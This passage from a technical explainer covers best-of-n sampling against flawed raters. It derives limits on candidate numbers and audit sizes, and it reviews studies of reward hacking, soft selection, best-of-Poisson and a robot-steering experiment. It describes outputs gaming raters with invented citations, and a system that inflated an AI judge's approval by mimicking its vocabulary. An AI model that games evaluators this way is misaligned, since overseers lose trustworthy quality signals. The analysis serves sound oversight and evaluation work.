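Under step 6, two successive best-of-3 selections use up a limit of nine, and best-of-4 with one chance to regenerate uses eight. If developers train the model on its winners, the old audit no longer describes the model that produces the candidates, and the operator has to return to step 2. One perfect round of training on best-of-9 winners would raise the invented citation's frequency from 0.5% to 4.4%, and the calculation below would give two candidates instead of nine.

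### Calculating n for the invented citation

Suppose the true quality of an ordinary output equals its approval percentile, on a scale from 0 to 1. An exploit outranks every ordinary output and is worth −L. The best of n ordinary outputs has an average quality of n/(n+1). An exploit wins with probability of about nε, and it then replaces an answer worth nearly 1 with one worth −L. So

average quality ≈ n/(n+1) − nε(1+L)

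One more candidate adds about 1/(n+1)² in quality and costs ε(1+L). The two are equal at

n ≈ 1/√(ε(1+L)) − 1

For the invented citation, ε is 0.005. If L = 1, the best n is 9. Calculated without the approximations, average quality is 0.49 for an unselected output, 0.82 for best-of-9 and 0.44 for best-of-64, which is worse than no selection. Any n from 4 to 20 keeps at least 84% of the possible gain.

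If L = 99, the formula gives 0.4, so the operator should not select at all. A single output is worth about zero on average, because the rare exploits cancel out the value of the other outputs. Adding a second candidate would lower that average by a third of the quality scale.

The table gives the best n for other frequencies and losses.

| Exploit frequency | L = 1 | L = 9 | L = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
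| 1 in 100 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 200 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 31 | 13 | 4 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 99 | 44 | 13 |
| 1 in a million | 706 | 315 | 99 |

Because of the square root, misestimating ε by a factor of four changes n by only about a factor of two. The same is true of 1 + L, which helps because few people can put a precise number on harm. One way to find L is to ask how many answers would have to improve from average to excellent to make up for one average answer turning into an exploit. If that number is k, then L = (k − 1)/2, so k = 3 gives L = 1 and k = 199 gives L = 99.

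The formula assumes that approval tracks quality perfectly apart from the exploits. If selection delivers only half of the expected percentile gain, the best n for L = 1 falls from 9 to about 6. If raters reject half of the invented citations, the effective frequency is 1 in 400 and the best n rises to 13. An operator who values an excellent answer far more than a good one would also want somewhat more candidates, because a percentile scale gives every step equal value.

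### What a clean audit leaves open

The auditors need enough time to apply the real standard, which for citations means looking up every source. If the usual raters repeat their usual quick reading, the operator only measures approval again. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) advises stating exactly what an independent check measures instead of treating it as the truth. For example, looking up titles in a library catalog would catch invented sources but not real sources that the answer misreports.

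Suppose the auditors read 300 random outputs and find no exploits. The chance of that is (1 − ε)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when ε is about 1%. The audit rules out, with 95% confidence, only frequencies above about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is three divided by the number of clean samples. At the invented citation's actual frequency of 0.5%, auditors reading 300 outputs would miss it 22% of the time.

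With the upper limit of 1% for ε, the formula allows six candidates for L = 1, two for L = 9 and no selection for L = 99. If the operator instead took the clean audit to mean that ε is zero, the formula would put no limit on n. To justify n candidates, the operator needs an audit of about 3(n+1)²(1+L) samples, all of them clean.

| Candidates (n) | Clean samples needed, L = 1 | L = 9 | L = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
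| 2 | 54 | 270 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 150 | 750 | 7,500 |
| 9 | 600 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 16 | 1,734 | 8,670 | 86,700 |
| 64 | 25,350 | 126,750 | about 1.3 million |

Few operators have the resources for the audits in the lower right of this table. Operators also have to allow for auditors' mistakes. If auditors catch only 80% of exploits, 300 clean samples count as 240, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 1.25%.

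Auditing winners finds top-rated exploits much faster than auditing random samples, because selection concentrates them. The invented citation appears in 7.7% of best-of-16 winners, so 300 winners would contain about 23. If 300 winners contained none, any exploit that always wins could make up at most about one in 1,600 of the reference model's outputs. That would support 27 candidates for L = 1, whereas 300 clean random samples would support six. Auditing winners also requires generating 4,800 candidates and rating them in the ordinary way, but it takes no more careful auditing.

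The audit should include both a random sample of outputs and winners chosen with the n that the operator plans to use, since which exploits win depends on the size of the pool. Without the random sample, the operator can't tell how selection changed the share of exploits. If exploits make up 0.5% of random outputs and 4% of best-of-9 winners, raters choose an exploit nearly every time the pool contains one. If they make up 0.5% of both, the problem lies in the reference model, and a lower n will not help much.

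*Whether or Where?* proves that if two sets of ratings lead to the same quality everywhere except in the best-rated fraction δ of outputs, their best-of-n results differ by at most nδ times the range of quality. A defect in the top 0.1% therefore barely shows in a test with 10 candidates but can dominate the results with several thousand. The paper concludes that nobody should extrapolate a rising quality curve beyond the largest pool they have tested.

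### Does quality have only one peak?

Testing is easier if quality rises to a single peak as n grows and then declines, because the operator can raise n until quality stops improving. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that average true quality either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once as selection gets stronger.

The theorem has three conditions. First, the ratio of the stronger rule's density to the weaker rule's must rise with the approval percentile u, so that stronger selection shifts probability towards better-rated outputs along the whole scale. For best-of-n, the ratio between n₂ and a smaller n₁ is (n₂/n₁)·u^(n₂−n₁), which rises with u. Second, the rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with n must rise continuously with u. For best-of-n, this rate is 1/n + log u. Third, true quality must have upper and lower bounds, which seems reasonable when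 people judge on a finite scale.

Four patterns are then possible. According to the theorem, the way true quality changes at the two ends of the approval scale determines which one occurs.

| Quality among the worst-rated outputs | Quality among the best-rated outputs | Predicted effect of raising n | Name in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with approval | Rises with approval | Steady improvement | Monotonic improvement |
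| Rises | Falls | Improvement, then decline | Reward hacking |
| Falls | Rises | Decline, then improvement | Reward grokking |
| Falls | Falls | Decline from the start | Immediate decline |

The theorem is too strong, however, as a variant of the running example shows. Suppose that answers with invented citations outrank all others but do no further harm, so their quality also ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose too that raters rank these answers correctly among themselves. Quality then rises with approval at both ends of the scale, which counts as steady improvement in the table. But the calculated average quality is 0.91 with 19 candidates, 0.70 with 400 and 0.81 with 1,000. The average rises at first and then falls. It rises again because a very large pool contains enough answers with invented citations for raters to pick a good one. The proof seems to mistakenly apply a result about a fixed function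 to one that changes with n.

*Whether or Where?* gives a weaker statement that holds. As n grows, the quality of best-of-n winners can switch between rising and falling no more often than quality does along the approval scale. If quality rises up to some percentile and only falls above it, the winners' quality has at most one turning point, so the operator can safely stop at the first extra candidate that brings no improvement. The case behind the formula for n meets this condition because all of its exploits are equally bad.

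### Finding the turning point from careful labels

Khalaf and colleagues also developed HedgeTune, a method for calculating the best setting from data. It needs a set of outputs that have both an approval score and a judgment of true quality. The method converts the scores to percentiles and, for best-of-n, looks for the n that satisfies

∫ quality(u) · (1 + n·log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1

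The equation describes the effect of raising n slightly, which produces more winners above the percentile e^(−1/n) and fewer below it. For n = 9, this is the 89th percentile. At the turning point, the quality gained above that percentile equals the quality lost below it.

In one of the paper's examples, quality is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which peaks at the 92nd percentile and drops to zero at the top. The average quality of the winners is proportional to n/((n+12)(n+13)), so 12 and 13 candidates are equally good and better than any other number. If the best possible output has a quality of 1, the average is 0.19 without selection, 0.68 with 12 candidates and 0.32 with 80.

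The main difficulty is getting the labels. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a one-time calibration with an AI judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. Such labels may be good enough for math, but an exploit that also fools the judge or the expensive model would be labeled high quality. For invented citations, the labels have to come from people who check the sources.

Most of the labels also have little influence on the result. With 64 candidates, half of the winners lie above roughly the 99th percentile, so in a random set of 1,000 labeled outputs, about 11 determine half of the result. The operator can use the auditors' time better by having them label a larger share of the top-rated outputs and weighting the labels to correct for the oversampling.

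A labeled pool of candidates for one prompt provides an estimate of the average true quality under best-of-n for every n up to the size of the pool. Four labeled candidates form six pairs, of which the top-rated candidate wins three, the second wins two and the third wins one. Weighting their true quality by 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 therefore gives the exact average for best-of-2 within that pool. The operator can then average over many prompts and compare values of n without collecting more judgments.

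The winner's curse also inflates the results of whichever n does best in such a comparison. *Whether or Where?* deals with this by choosing a cap on half of the data and testing it on the other half. The researchers applied a cap only if the four top-rated answers out of 32 were worse than average in the first half. Across 70 combinations of task and scoring method, failures among the top-rated answers were rare, and all occurred in code generation. The test was about as good as ordinary ranking accuracy at predicting where a cap would help.

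Another of their experiments shows why a test has to match real use. A reward model called Tulu chose among answers to math problems. When it was given both the question and the answer, accuracy was highest at 64 candidates. When the researchers hid the question, accuracy peaked at four candidates and had fallen by six percentage points at 256. An operator who redesigns the rating form or shortens what raters see should therefore repeat the test, even if the raters and the reference model are the same.

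*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* proposes a stopping rule that needs no labels. After at least 32 candidates, the rule fits two overlapping normal distributions to the approval scores, and the higher one is assumed to contain the correct answers. Sampling stops if the lower group's scores vary more and the estimated turning point has passed. With a reward model that often caused declines, the rule improved accuracy on the affected problems and saved samples. It won't catch a high-scoring answer with an invented citation, because that answer would fall in the group assumed to be correct.

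### Soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson

*Soft best-of-n* samples n candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λs), where s is the candidate's approval score. With λ = 0, every candidate is equally likely to be picked. As λ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which introduced the method, proves that with λ fixed, the average score of the chosen candidate approaches a limit as n grows. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so adding candidates eventually adds almost no further selection.

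The strength of the rule depends on whether the scores are percentiles or raw values. With percentiles and λ = 5, selecting from a very large pool makes the top outputs about five times as likely as before and gives a mean percentile of 81%. Best-of-4 makes any output at most four times as likely and gives a mean percentile of 80%. Soft selection from a large pool therefore has almost the same effect as best-of-4 but needs many more samples. With raw scores, an exploit that scores far above the rest can still be selected nearly every time, so converting to percentiles is safer.

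In *Best-of-Poisson*, which Khalaf and colleagues introduced, the operator draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ for each prompt, adds one, samples that many candidates and keeps the best. The winner's density at percentile u is (1 + μu)·e^(μ(u−1)), and its mean percentile is 1 − 1/μ + (1 − e^(−μ))/μ². The density is highest at u = 1, where it equals μ + 1, so the method never upweights an output by more than the average number of candidates.

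Khalaf and colleagues show numerically that best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of the lowest KL divergence possible for its mean percentile. Ordinary best-of-n is almost as close. With μ = 9, best-of-Poisson has a mean percentile of 90.1% and a KL divergence of 1.315 nats, and best-of-n would need about 1.320 nats for the same percentile. In practice, its advantage over best-of-n is that μ can take any positive value, so an operator can set an average of 2.5 candidates. But it treats prompts unevenly, and with μ = 9, about 4% of them get 16 or more candidates.

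Khalaf and colleagues tested all three rules in two experiments with Pythia, a family of small open language models. In the first, a model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and a reward model's scores stood in for true quality. The researchers then corrupted the approval scores at the top of the range, so that better summaries there received lower scores. Even when they corrupted only the top 5%, well-tuned soft selection did about 10% better than best-of-n with about 50 or more candidates.

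The second experiment used 1,000 prompts with 12,600 responses each and a gold reward model trained on human preferences. The researchers trained much smaller reward models, with 44 million parameters, on 10,000 to 80,000 of the gold model's comparisons. They used clean labels in some runs and 25% label noise in others, to imitate disagreement among people. They then scored the responses to 800 of the prompts.

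In some runs, quality rose and then fell, and the decline was more pronounced with noisy labels or fewer comparisons. In other runs, quality fell from the start, so a single candidate was best. In a few, it fell or stayed level at first and rose only with very many candidates. An operator who stopped testing early in one of these runs would have wrongly concluded that selection could never help.

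Soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached about the same peak as best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Its advantage was that it then stayed nearly level as the pool grew. The theorem about a single turning point does not cover soft best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues found that tuning soft best-of-n was numerically unstable, and they do not report testing the tuned settings on separate prompts.

### A robot choosing among 75 actions

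*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested hard and soft selection on a simulated robot. A model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a second simulation stood in for the rater by predicting how much progress each would make and whether it would break a safety rule. The robot followed the best-scored sequence for five steps before choosing again. An episode could last 200 steps, so "best-of-75" could mean 40 selections in a row.

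The researchers gave the scoring simulation one of three faults: random errors in the predicted positions of objects, a simulated arm that responded too weakly to commands, or one that responded too strongly. They ran 60 tasks ten times each. The first table gives the results at one and 75 candidates, with the three faults pooled.

| | One candidate | 75 candidates, faulty scoring | 75 candidates, accurate scoring |
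|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Broke a safety rule | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

On average, selection with faulty scores still helped slightly, but in some groups of tasks, adding candidates made results worse. In difficult tasks near people, with a simulated arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at 30 candidates to 70% at 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The researchers picked these groups after seeing the results, so the groups illustrate what can happen but don't show how common it is.

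The number of unsafe choices that the faulty simulation had predicted to be safe also grew with n. Between n = 5 and n = 75, it rose from 95 to 161 under position errors, and from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42 under the two arm faults. A filter that rejected every action predicted to be unsafe could not remove these choices, because it relied on the same faulty predictions.

Soft selection among the 75 candidates helped modestly. The next table compares ordinary selection with the setting that did best out of four.

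| Fault in the scoring | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, soft | Violations, best-of-75 | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position errors | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm too weak | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so the standard error for safe completion is about two percentage points. The researchers chose and evaluated the settings on the same tasks, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. For both arm faults, soft selection completed more tasks safely than hard selection did with accurate scores. This could be chance, or always taking the action with the best short-term score could be a poor strategy in itself. Khattar and colleagues found that no single setting was best for every fault.

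They also varied the total score's weights on safety and progress. For the position errors, the fitted weight on safety was zero, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%. The new weights helped slightly when the arm responded too strongly and made both measures worse when it responded too weakly. Tuning to a score can therefore fail even when the operator has accurate labels for fitting, if the fitted choices don't carry over to use.

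### Signs that the limit is too loose

The clearest sign that selection is exploiting the rater is that approval keeps rising while audited quality stalls. Wahi describes a production system in which a prompt change raised an AI judge's approval rate for the system's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Comparing approval with quality also works for best-of-n. Wahi suggests subtracting the gap between the two that existed before optimization, so that a rater's equal generosity to everything isn't mistaken for evidence of exploits.

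Another sign is that winners converge on features that the written standard doesn't mention. Some loss of variety is expected, because all selection reduces it. The operator can compare winners with random candidates for the same prompts, looking at length, layout, stock phrases and cited sources. If winners contain twice as many citations as other candidates and the standard doesn't address how many to include, the auditors should look up those citations first.

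A third sign is that raters reverse their choices when they look again with more time. Some reversals are inevitable even without exploits, because the winner's curse makes winners look worse on average at a second rating. To separate the two causes, the operator can show the same winner and runner-up to two groups of raters, one with the original time limit and one with several times as long. Ordinary noise affects both groups, so if the slower group reverses many more choices, raters were missing something under the original limit, and their reasons for reversing may show what it was.

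An operator needs to decide in advance when to lower n. Suppose auditors check 100 winners a month in a best-of-9 system, where the calculation predicts about four invented citations. If the calculation is right, ten or more would occur in only about 1% of months, so the operator could commit to reducing n to six if that happens. Six is the right value for L = 1 if the frequency has doubled. This rule is slow. After a real doubling, it would take effect in the first month only 36% of the time and within three months about 74%. A larger monthly audit would catch the change sooner.

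Raising n should require a new audit, however much approval would improve.

### When to use a smaller n, a quantilizer or soft selection

A smaller n is usually the best choice when people read the candidates, since it saves their time and keeps the cap low without tuning probabilities. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate, provided the reward model usually gives the better of two typical outputs the higher score. More complicated rules are mainly useful when the operator cannot choose n well or has another reason to keep a large pool.

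A quantilizer is worth considering when candidates are easy to generate and score and exploits tend to get the very highest ratings. Under the same assumptions as the formula for n, its average quality is about 1 − q/2 − ε(1+L)/q, which is highest at q = √(2ε(1+L)). For the invented citation with L = 1, the best q is 0.14, which means selecting from roughly the best-rated seventh. Picking at random from the top 4 of 28 candidates gives an average quality of about 0.85, compared with 0.82 for best-of-9, and lowers the chance of an invented citation from 4.4% to 3.5%. For L = 99, the best q is 1, which again means no selection.

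Soft selection suits systems where a reward model already scores a large pool and the operator has enough careful labels to tune λ. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) compared soft selection with best-of-n, using a strong and a weak reward model, and found that soft selection helped limit the decline in quality when the reward model was weak. Sriraman and Block's penalized version of best-of-n has a stronger guarantee, because with a suitable penalty its win rate does not fall as the pool grows.

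If exploits are common in the audit, changing the selection rule won't help much. The operator would do better to improve the reference model, or to check candidates for the specific fault before anyone rates them. A program that looks up every cited source could remove most invented citations, and a new audit of the filtered outputs might then justify a larger n.
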